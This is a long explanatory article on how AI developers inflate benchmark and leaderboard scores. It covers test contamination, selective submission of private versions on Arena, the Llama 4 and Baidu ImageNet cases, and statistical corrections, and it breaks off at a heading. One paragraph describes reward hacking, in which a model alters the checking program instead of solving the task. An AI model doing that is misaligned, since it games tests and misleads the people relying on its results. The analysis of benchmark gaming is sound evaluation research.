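# Gaming of public AI leaderboards and benchmarks: how to judge a published score and run a test that resists tuning

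## What public benchmarks are and why developers optimise for them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their benchmark scores or by users' votes. Companies, universities and governments run both. Some benchmarks test language models on exam questions, and others test them on fixing bugs in real software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests how reliably face recognition systems match photographs of the same person.

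Developers quote benchmark results when they release a system, and customers and investors use them to choose between products they cannot easily test. A developer therefore gains from a higher score even when the system has become no more useful. People reading a leaderboard may not be able to tell from the score alone whether a system has really improved.

### How a benchmark works

A developer trains a system on one set of examples, the training data. The benchmark's makers hold back a separate test set, for which they know the right answers. A scoring rule turns the system's answers on the test set into a number, which determines its rank among competing systems. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, calls this a simple trick: developers may do anything they like with the training data, and only the test set counts for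 the ranking. MMLU, for years the standard benchmark for language models, has a test set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and the score is the share that a model answers correctly.

The test set stands in for similar items that the system will meet later, which works only if the system has no special advantage on the test items. Suppose a system can solve 70% of algebra problems of a certain kind, and a benchmark contains 100 of them. If 20 of those problems were in the training data with their answers, and the system memorised them, it would get all 20 right, plus about 56 of the other 80, and score about 76. On 100 newly written problems it would score about 70.

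Researchers call the cause contamination, meaning the presence of test items, their answers or close copies in a system's training data. But the extra six points could also appear without a leak if the developer adjusted the system dozens of times, checked each version against the same 100 problems, and kept whatever raised the score. Some of those changes would make the system better at algebra, but others would only suit these 100 problems. Whether through contamination or repeated adjustment, the system becomes overfitted to the test, so it does better on that test than on fresh items of the same kind. A reader can't tell from the published 76 whether it came from contamination, from repeated adjustment, or from a system that can solve 76% of all such problems.

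A test can also mislead when developers do nothing to game it, because its items may not measure the ability it is named for. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition. This is a design fault, so a high score on such a test does not necessarily mean the developer exploited it.

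### What counts as gaming

Gaming is anything a developer does that raises a published score without a matching gain in the ability the score is supposed to measure. It need not break a rule or be intended to deceive. By this broad definition, most developers game benchmarks to some degree, but some practices distort scores much more than others.

The mildest form of optimising for a benchmark is ordinary tuning, in which a developer who knows the format of a test prepares the system for that format. At the other extreme, the developer trains the system on the test questions and answers. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) treats both as optimising for the metric, with the second more severe. Other practices fall between these two. Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that some developers prepare for SWE-bench, a test built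 from real bug reports and feature requests, by choosing training examples that closely resemble its tasks. This can have an effect close to memorisation even if no test item leaks.

Selective reporting can improve a system's published results without changing the system. A developer can test several versions and publish only the best result, which was part of the dispute over Meta's Llama 4 model in 2025. It can also leave out benchmarks on which the system does badly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 gave no score for MMLU or for the mathematics test MATH-500. One innocent reason is that several leading models already score above 90 on MMLU, so it no longer separates them. Developers also drop tests to save money or to make a product look better, and an outsider often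 cannot tell which reason applied.

People can disagree about whether a practice was fair even when the facts are known. In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, the language researcher Ehud Reiter discusses OpenAI's published score for its o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a revised version of SWE-bench. The score was much higher than the one an outside researcher got by running the test himself. Reiter thought that OpenAI's changes to the procedure could perhaps be defended, but he still called them gaming because nobody could any longer compare the score with other developers' results.

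A model can also cheat on its own during a test, for example by altering the program that checks its work instead of solving the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report in which the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to do this on complex tasks. Reward hacking can inflate a benchmark score just as contamination can, but the developer may not know about it, and finding it means reading the record of what the model did.

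### An early case: Baidu and ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest in recognising what the photographs show. They kept the answers to the test set on their own server. Teams could submit their systems' guesses for scoring at most twice a week.

In June 2015 the organisers announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had broken the limit. According to ImageNet (2015), the team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, with more than 40 of them in five days in March. The limit of two a week would have allowed about 48 over the whole period. The organisers named two advantages of the extra submissions. A team can submit many nearly identical systems and keep the one that happens to score best, a gain they called "small but potentially significant".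 It can also use the test scores to guide its research, when it should be using the training data and a separate practice set.

The team needed no access to the answers for either. Matthew Zeiler, head of the AI company Clarifai, said in Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) that limited access is the whole reason for keeping a test set on a separate server. The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked it to stay out of the contest for 12 months. Baidu first called it an honest mistake. Later, the South China Morning Post reported, the company said that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and it dismissed one team member.

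### Goodhart's law, and why benchmarks worked anyway

Such cases illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The record of popular leaderboards is mixed and doesn't support a strict reading of the law, under which all of them would be worthless.

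Evidence from the years before large language models suggests that benchmark rankings can stay reliable despite heavy reuse of a test set. Statisticians advise researchers to use a test set only once, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and used them thousands of times. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, appears in more than 15,000 papers, so we would expect the field to have overfitted to it badly. Yet Hardt reports that popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Researchers also built a deliberately different collection, ImageNot, retrained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and found the same order again. Scores did not carry over, even between similar collections, and Hardt concludes that rankings are the main thing benchmarks offer science.

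*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* reaches a compatible result from more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could repeatedly check their progress against one hidden set, while the organisers used a second set only once, to decide the final ranking. If repeated checking had led to heavy overfitting, the two rankings would have differed substantially, but the researchers found little evidence of this. The Baidu team's 200 submissions therefore probably gave it a small advantage, which mattered because the leading teams were close together.

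The force of Goodhart's law depends partly on what a reader wants from the score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* likens the two main uses of a benchmark to a compass and a certificate. Someone who uses a benchmark as a compass wants to know which of two methods is better, and can tolerate scores that are all somewhat too high. Someone who uses it as a certificate wants to know whether a system is good enough for a job, so the score itself has to be accurate. If pressure inflates every competitor's score by about the same amount, readers can still use the benchmark to compare methods, but not to judge whether a system is good enough.

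The design of a test also affects how easily it can be gamed. A fixed test that anyone can download, answers included, is the easiest to game. Replacing the items regularly makes gaming harder, but Baack and colleagues note that such a test takes more work to build and that its makers must retest older systems before comparing them with newer ones.

The reassuring findings apply less well to language models. ImageNet contestants mostly used the same known training set, whereas language models learn from enormous collections of web pages whose contents outsiders do not know. A worse model may therefore rank above a better one because its training prepared it more closely for the test, which Hardt compares to cramming. He also points out that language model benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking, and that adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the strongest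 ones. Results from CIFAR-10 and Kaggle are therefore rather weak evidence about a chatbot leaderboard in 2026.

The case for public benchmarks is still strong. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two that changed the direction of the field. In 1987 a speech recognition benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that the leading AI methods did no better than supposedly "dumb" statistical ones, and the disappointment helped dry up funding for years. In 2012 a neural network beat every other method on ImageNet by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning, the approach behind current AI systems. Shared tests settled both questions in public, and few developers would have volunteered the first result. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how benchmarks began as an aid to funding decisions and became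 the main way to justify a new method.

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and Quanta sums up his current view as that they are broken but fixable. In his 2026 book, which has the same title as his essay, he sets out to explain why benchmarks worked, arguing that the field never found out and can no longer count on its luck. His view seems a fair reading of the evidence. Without common tests, buyers would have only developers' own descriptions, which are even easier to distort.

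### What a high rank is worth

Developers now announce most of their results themselves, in press releases and blog posts, and choose which benchmarks to mention. Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Of the 231 benchmarks they counted, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared for only one model. The most popular benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%.

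Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they published scores, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. They also disagreed about what some benchmarks measured. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others offered it as evidence of reasoning or, in one case, of "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers also kept citing Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, after faults in it were reported. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test came after this estimate.

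None of this proves that any particular score was inflated. A developer with a new kind of product may find no outside test for it and have to write one. Baack and colleagues also left out the longer technical documents that accompany many releases, where developers may report results that the announcement omits. Their figures do show how free developers are to choose the comparison, and how seldom a reader can make a like-for-like comparison between two announcements.

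Developers have continued to publish benchmark scores with new models. *SLR-Eval* (2026) lists 39 releases by six developers between October 2025 and October 2026 with scores on public coding benchmarks. When Meta and OpenAI launched new models on the same day in 2026, both cited benchmarks that the same University of Washington student had helped to build, according to ACTION's *JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran*.

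Developers optimise for benchmarks partly because buyers rely on them. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) writes that companies choose programming tools by the same scores that developers use to promote them. He thinks many of the rankings do not deserve this trust, and cites SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and retired in February 2026. The practitioners interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024) were more cautious and valued benchmarks mainly as a first, relative indication of how good a model is, though a poor score could still end a model's development.

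Investors also pay attention to benchmark scores. Hardt notes that chief executives recite their companies' MMLU scores to shareholders, and Reiter wrote that leaderboard positions had come to be "worth real money". After the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in January 2025, large US technology stocks temporarily lost more than $1 trillion in value. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) links the fall to the model's strong performance against systems that had cost far more. Because cost mattered as well as scores, the episode doesn't show how much one place in a ranking is worth. On Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers, fewer than 25 points separated the best models of the top four companies in March 2026, so a slight gain from any source was enough to change the order.

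In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) observes that developers have a fairly clear, though expensive, method for raising a score, but that no comparable method exists for building a meaningful test at the frontier of the field. Until one does, developers will tend to improve their scores faster than anyone improves the tests.

### Questions to put to a score

A reader who meets a new score in an announcement can get a long way by asking five things about it.

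1. How many attempts were there? The best of thirty versions has had thirty chances to be lucky, and the announcement will usually mention one.
2. Had the system seen the test? The risk is highest when the questions and answers were public before training ended.
3. How did the developer run it? Prompts, tools and repeated tries can all move the result. Stanford HAI notes documented cases in which models did worse in independent tests than in their developers' own reports.
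4. Who held the answers? OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and then advertised its o3 model's score on it. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI and the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, kept the funding secret until o3's release, and that OpenAI's undertaking not to train on the problems was only verbal.
5. Is this the system in use? The version that earned the score may differ from the one that customers receive, or the developer may have changed the product since.

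## Asking how many versions were tried before the best was published

Selective submission, or publishing only the best of several versions, raises a developer's score even when all the versions are equally good. Luck affects every test result, and the highest-scoring version has usually had more of it than the others. The best-documented example comes from Arena, where researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of a model shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

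### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena calls each vote on a pair of answers a battle. Users write the prompts themselves and may also declare a tie. Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves for ranking sports players. It gives each model a strength, β, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

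P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A))

Arena's software finds the strengths that make the observed votes as probable as possible, then converts them to points:

rating = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

On this scale, a model should win about 64% of its battles against one rated 100 points lower, and about 54% against one rated 25 points lower.

The formula lets Arena compare two models that have never been matched directly, as long as they have opponents in common. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a long critique of Arena, gives three conditions for this. The votes for each model must be a fair sample of how it performs. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C. A chain of battles must link every model to every other. Selective submission undermines the first condition, because the published version was chosen partly for its favourable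 votes.

A rating is only an estimate, even when the sample of votes is fair. Its standard error, or typical random error, is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. This assumes evenly matched opponents, which is roughly true near the top of the leaderboard.

### Why the best of several results is too high

Suppose a developer tests two equally good versions of a model, each with a true rating of 1,400 and a standard error of 10 points. One might score 1,407 and the other 1,394, and the developer publishes the 1,407. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. Over many repetitions the two scores would average 1,400, so the published score would be too high by half the average gap. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the average gap is 1.13 standard errors, which makes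 the published score too high by an average of 0.56 standard errors, or 5.6 points.

The same reasoning works for any number of versions. Let F(x) be the probability that one version's result is x or lower. The probability that all n results are x or lower is F(x) multiplied by itself n times, or F(x)^n, which is smaller. High values are therefore more likely for the best result than for a single one, and the average excess is the area between the two curves:

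expected excess = ∫ [F(x) − F(x)^n] dx

Singh and colleagues prove that this is positive whenever there are at least two versions and any random error. For bell-shaped errors, the figures are as follows.

| Equally good versions tested | Excess with a standard error of 10 points (about 1,200 votes each) | Excess with a standard error of 6.3 points (3,000 votes each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
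| 10 | 15.4 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 14.3 |

The first few versions add the most to the best score, and going from 27 to 50 adds very little. An excess of 20 points could still change the order of the leading companies' best models, whose scores were very close in March 2026.

### Separating luck from real differences

In practice, a developer usually has several versions, trained on different data or with different settings, and some really are better than others. Choosing the best is ordinary product development. Testing the chosen version again would tend to remove the part of its lead that came from luck and leave the part that came from real quality.

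We can estimate how much of the winner's lead over the average version is luck and how much is real from the spread of the results. If the true ratings and the errors both follow bell curves, the share due to luck is the square of the standard error divided by the square of the standard deviation of the measured ratings. Suppose 50 versions have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each is measured with 3,000 votes. The best result will be about 47 points above the average version, with about 4 of those points due to luck and 43 to a real difference. If the versions were identical, the best result would be about 14 points above the average, entirely because of luck.

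A real difference in Arena ratings reflects how often users vote for a model's answers, which may not match what a customer needs. For example, the software developer Simon Willison writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that answers with bulleted lists, or of a certain length, tend to do better. A developer with many versions can pick the one whose style voters like most. That version's higher rating will survive a retest, but it may be no better at writing contracts or fixing software.

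### The Llama 4 case

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, an experimental version of the model ranked second on Arena. This version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one Meta had released to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised to optimise for human preference, and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, added the released version to the leaderboard, and promised to update its rules.

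Branford and Kraft quote an interview published in January 2026 in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. His claim goes further than Arena's complaint, which concerned one model on one leaderboard. If LeCun is right, no single version of Llama 4 could have achieved all the published scores.

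Random error probably played little part in this case. The experimental version may have been better at winning votes, and if so, fresh votes would have confirmed its rating. The rating misled people because they thought it described the model they could download, and only a test of the released version could correct that.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

The paper by Singh and colleagues appeared at the end of the same month. Eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere, an AI company, so they were criticising a ranking in which their employer's models competed. The team began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models to users less often than rival models. They combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

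Arena left private versions out of the data it released, so the researchers looked for them with a script that entered battles and asked the models who they were. The script took part in about 150 battles a day from January to March 2025, 5,864 in all. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ratings. The researchers found 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found none from university laboratories.

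These counts are approximate. Some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and 14 private models gave no answer that identified their maker. The three months fell just before the Llama 4 release, so Meta may have stood out more than it would have at another time. But the researchers saw only a sample of battles, so they may have missed some versions from other companies.

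There were also earlier signs of private testing. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a second Google model took first place the next day. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that Google could have retaken the lead so quickly without testing several versions at once.

The researchers measured the effect directly by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena under different names. One received a rating of 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been serious candidates for release. These received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

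The ratings of the identical copies had error margins of about 20 points either way, so chance would often produce a gap of 17 points. The gap still shows how easily a developer could gain a few places by submitting the same model twice. The 38-point gap between the larger versions is harder to explain by chance, but it comes from only one pair, and one of the two ratings had a margin of up to 29 points.

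**Unequal access to users' data.** A developer that runs its own model can keep the prompts Arena sends to it. By the paper's estimate, Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose licences carry some restrictions, together received 29.7%. Another 41 fully open models received 8.9%.

Three practices contributed to this. More private versions bring in more prompts, and Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. Arena also showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in about 34% of the sampled battles, while the small company Reka never exceeded 3.3%. The daily samples contained only 100 to 200 battles, so the percentages are rough, but a tenfold difference is too large to be chance. Finally, developers that ran their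 own models received every prompt sent to those models, while developers whose models ran on another company's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data.

**The gain from training on Arena data.** The researchers trained one of Cohere's smaller models on three mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data, with the same amount of training each time. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with OpenAI's GPT-4o choosing the better answer in place of human voters. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% version won 42.7% and the 70% version won 49.9%. The paper's summary reports the gain as 112%, which is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%.

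On MMLU, a test of college-level knowledge, the same three models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that Arena data improved performance on Arena's kind of prompt without making the model better in general. The evidence for that is rather thin, since a multiple-choice exam would not show whether a model had become better at conversation. Their argument from repeated prompts is stronger. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a developer with one month's prompts already has some of the next month's test.

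Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by March and April 2025, mostly without any announcement. The proportions were fairly similar for open-weight (87.8%), fully open (89%) and proprietary models (80%).

Removal can still distort the rankings, because what users ask for changes over time. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but was removed before this growth keeps a rating based mostly on English. The researchers simulated 2,000 battles among four models, gradually changing the type of task. When they removed one model halfway through, the final order of all four changed. In a second simulation, with seven models, they restricted which models could be compared, and four of the seven were ranked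 incorrectly. The simulations show what could go wrong on Arena, but they don't estimate how many real models are ranked incorrectly.

### Arena's reply and the authors' answer

Arena published a list of factual objections and some promised changes. The most important objection was to the paper's estimate of the gain from private testing, which the first version put at about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note linked from the reply, explains that the researchers had drawn random numbers from a bell curve and reported the highest. The result depended entirely on the width of the curve, which they had chosen themselves. When Arena simulated 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, the best scored only about 11 points too high.

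Arena was right about the original calculation. In the revised paper, Singh and colleagues simulated battles, computed ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, and treated identical and different versions separately. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, they estimate an excess of 17.7 points. Their quick approximation gives a somewhat high result, and the exact calculation gives the 14.3 in the table above. The two sides therefore roughly agree on how much luck adds.

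They still disagree about versions that really differ. The revised paper puts the gain from testing 20 of them at about 50 points, though a summary box still has the old figure of 100 points from ten. For a gain of 50 points, the versions' scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Nobody outside the companies knows whether that is realistic, because the companies have not published the scores of the versions they dropped. The only direct evidence in the paper is the pair of Cohere models that scored 38 points apart.

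Arena doesn't regard this larger gain as a bias. It replied that any substantial rise must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This defence is reasonable if Arena claims to measure only users' votes, but it is weaker for the many readers who take the rating as a measure of general quality, because private testing lets a developer choose the version that best suits Arena's voters.

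The other objections were narrower:

- **Identical copies with different ratings.** Arena pointed out that the error margins overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. The authors had not claimed one, and the revised paper prints the margins.
- **Favoured companies.** Arena said any developer may submit as many versions as its system has room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The paper's evidence that only some developers knew about private testing is indirect, since it rests mainly on the absence of university models.
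- **An unstated policy.** Arena had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. But it also promised that future rules would "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the old ones had not made this clear.
- **The share of open models.** Arena put it at 40.9%, against 8.8% in the paper. The lower figure covered only fully open models. Adding the open-weight ones gives 38.6% in the revised paper, so this was mostly a disagreement about definitions.
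- **The 112% gain.** Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment says nothing certain about Arena itself. The authors replied that ArenaHard's rankings match Arena's very closely, with a correlation of 98.6%. That correlation comes from comparing different companies' models, and it may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The 112% should not be read as a gain in Arena rating.
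- **Unequal exposure.** Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, and said it does so to give visitors a better experience.

Willison was disappointed by Arena's first public response, which stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. He thought this avoided the main point, because the company can still choose what to release after seeing all the private scores. He wanted a note beside each leading model showing how many versions its developer had tested and how they had scored. In its summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Cohere goes further and recommends that developers test at most three versions at a time and not be allowed to withdraw a score after submission.

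Singh, Nan and colleagues maintained their main findings in slides for the NeurIPS conference in late 2025, which again presented the private testing, the unequal access to data, the training gain and the removal of models.

### What the rules require in 2026

Arena changed its rules within a month of the dispute. Under the version that LMArena (2025) published on 27 May, if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena labelled the rating "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena also began to keep a public list of retired models.

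Arena's rules have since become stricter about what a company releases. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, in the version in force in October 2026, requires a developer that wants a score before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. These rules address what happened in the Llama 4 case.

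Arena's rules do much less about selective submission. Developers may still test as many private versions as Arena's system can handle. They receive the results privately and may withdraw a version before its test is complete. The rules don't require anyone to publish the number of versions tested or the scores of dropped versions. Arena also still gives developers conversation data from these private tests to help them improve their models.

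Any model tested anonymously now has a "preliminary" score until it has collected enough fresh votes after release. This rule is broader than the 2025 version, which applied only above ten versions, but the text no longer includes the number of votes required. That number matters if Arena keeps the earlier votes in the calculation. Suppose the best of 27 equal versions starts out 12.7 points too high after 3,000 votes. Adding 2,000 fresh votes to the old ones would reduce the excess only to about 7.6 points. If Arena counted only the fresh votes, the expected excess would be zero immediately.

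### The same problem on fixed benchmarks

Arena can keep collecting votes, but most benchmarks have a fixed number of tasks, and a model may do well partly because those tasks happen to suit it. When a leaderboard ranks many models of similar ability, the one at the top has probably been lucky in this way, even if every developer submitted only one version. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

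Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks ("SOTA" is short for "state of the art", the usual term for the best result so far). Their method, a variant of what statisticians call the bootstrap, uses the results of every model on every task:

1. Draw a random sample of tasks from the benchmark, allowing repeats. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, they draw 268.
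2. Rank all the models on this sample alone, and note by how much the winner's score exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the average.
4. Shrink the average to allow for the fact that a small sample contains more luck than the full benchmark.

The result estimates how much of the leader's published score is luck. The samples have to be smaller than the benchmark. The standard method uses full-size samples and can give a wrong estimate when the leading models are almost tied, because it treats the small gaps between them as real. In a smaller sample, random variation is large enough to hide those gaps.

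The best-known benchmark in the study is SWE-bench Verified, a since-retired test of fixing real software bugs. Xu and colleagues used February 2026 results for 173 systems on 500 tasks. Two systems shared first place with 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. In the repeated samples, the two leaders each came first about 30% of the time, and the third-place system came first 26% of the time. The researchers concluded that the test could not reliably separate the top 13 systems.

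The following table shows six of the 14 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Leader's score | After correction | Models the test cannot separate from the leader, including the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 of 81 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 of 7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 of 14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 of 173 |
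| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 of 208 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 of 63 |

Half of the 14 corrections are below one point, and the one for WildBench is 0.09. The largest, 3.86 points, is for a test with 50 tasks. Luck of this kind cannot explain a lead of five or ten points on a benchmark with several hundred tasks. It matters mainly when a developer claims a record by a fraction of a point, or when the benchmark is very short. The researchers estimate that halving the excess takes about four times as many tasks.

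They checked the method by splitting each benchmark in half at random, ranking the models on one half and scoring them on the other. The leader's score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. They also created artificial benchmarks on which they knew each model's true ability, and the correction reduced the error on these from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The correction helps on average, but it can be too large or too small in a particular case.

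The calculation cannot detect private testing, however, because it includes only the models on the leaderboard. If a developer tried 27 versions and submitted one, the luck involved in choosing that one remains in the score. Outsiders can't easily estimate how much that luck adds. A score of 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If ten equally good versions succeeded and failed independently, the best would score nearly three points too high on average. But versions of the same model tend to fail on the same tasks, so the gain is probably smaller.

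### What to ask for

The most useful fact is how many versions the developer tested on the benchmark, including those it abandoned. Together with the error margin, it gives a rough upper estimate of how much luck has added to the score. Suppose an Arena rating has a 95% margin of 12 points either way, and the developer tested ten versions. The standard error is about half the margin, or 6 points, and the highest rating among ten equally good versions will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. Luck may therefore have added about 9 points. A 5-point lead over the next model would then mean very little, but a 40-point lead would still be convincing.

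If a developer publishes the scores of all its versions, readers can better estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck. If the ten ratings have a standard deviation of about 7 points and each has a standard error of 6, luck accounts for roughly three-quarters of the winner's lead over the average version. If the standard deviation is instead 20 points, luck accounts for less than a tenth. In that case the winning version really does better on this benchmark, and a buyer should ask whether it also does better on other tests.

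When a developer will not disclose these figures, a fresh test of the version customers receive can largely replace them. On Arena, this means a rating based only on votes cast after release. On a fixed benchmark, it means new tasks of the same kind, since rerunning the same tasks would reproduce most of the luck in the first score. Whoever runs the retest should publish the result whether or not it is lower.

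## Finding out whether the test leaked into training

A developer that tests only one version can still publish an inflated score if the training data contained the test items or something close to them. Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders usually have to look for signs of contamination in a model's output and in how its score changes on new items. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable across kinds of contamination, stages of training and levels of access to the model. Several imperfect checks can still provide good evidence when their results agree.

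### Four routes from the test into the model

Accidental contamination usually comes from the web. People post benchmark questions, answers and discussions online, and the programs that collect web pages for training pick them up. A model trained on enough copies of a test item may be able to reproduce it word for word.

A developer can also train on the test items deliberately. This leaves the same kinds of traces as accidental leakage, but often stronger ones, because the developer can repeat the items until the model has learned them. But a recited item does not prove intent, because a test file that a web crawler happened to collect looks just like one that an employee added.

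Training on close imitations of test items is harder to detect, because searches for copied text find nothing. A developer can write thousands of practice problems in the style of a benchmark, or have another model write them, without using any test items. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls heavy practice on one type of task "biased overtraining" and treats it separately from leaked items. There is little to object to if the practice problems teach arithmetic in general, since the model will also do better on fresh problems. But if they follow particular test items closely, much of the gain will be limited to those items.

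Finally, a developer can choose training data by its effect on the test score. It might train small models on several data mixtures, run each on the benchmark, and keep the mixture that scores best. Searching the training data for test items won't reveal this, because the items never enter it. Only a fresh test can reveal the advantage, which may be too small to notice.

### Searching the training data

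The usual search for leaked test items cuts each item into overlapping runs of several words and looks for the same runs in the training text. *CoEval* (2026), which describes a way to generate new test items, used runs of 13 words to compare 400 of its items with 491 from five well-known public benchmarks. Developers run similar searches before training to remove test items from the text.

Small changes to the wording can defeat this method. Take the problem "Maria buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 7 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she keep?" It has 20 words, so it contains eight runs of 13 consecutive words. All eight include the word "gives", so a copy with "hands" instead matches none of them. The method misses paraphrases and translations for the same reason. Some developers also compare texts by meaning, which catches more paraphrases but can flag problems that are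 similar without being copies.

A match between test and training data doesn't prove that the model benefited. The developers of Llemma, a family of mathematics models, published their training data and reported that it contained a very small number of problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) found that these models did about as well on newly written problems as on GSM8K, so the few leaked ones had made little difference.

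Larger amounts of overlap may matter more. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan examined HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. Models did better on the exercises that most resembled their training data than on those that least resembled it, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Part of the gap may be due to difficulty rather than leakage, since the most common exercises are probably also among the easiest.

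### Asking the model to complete test items

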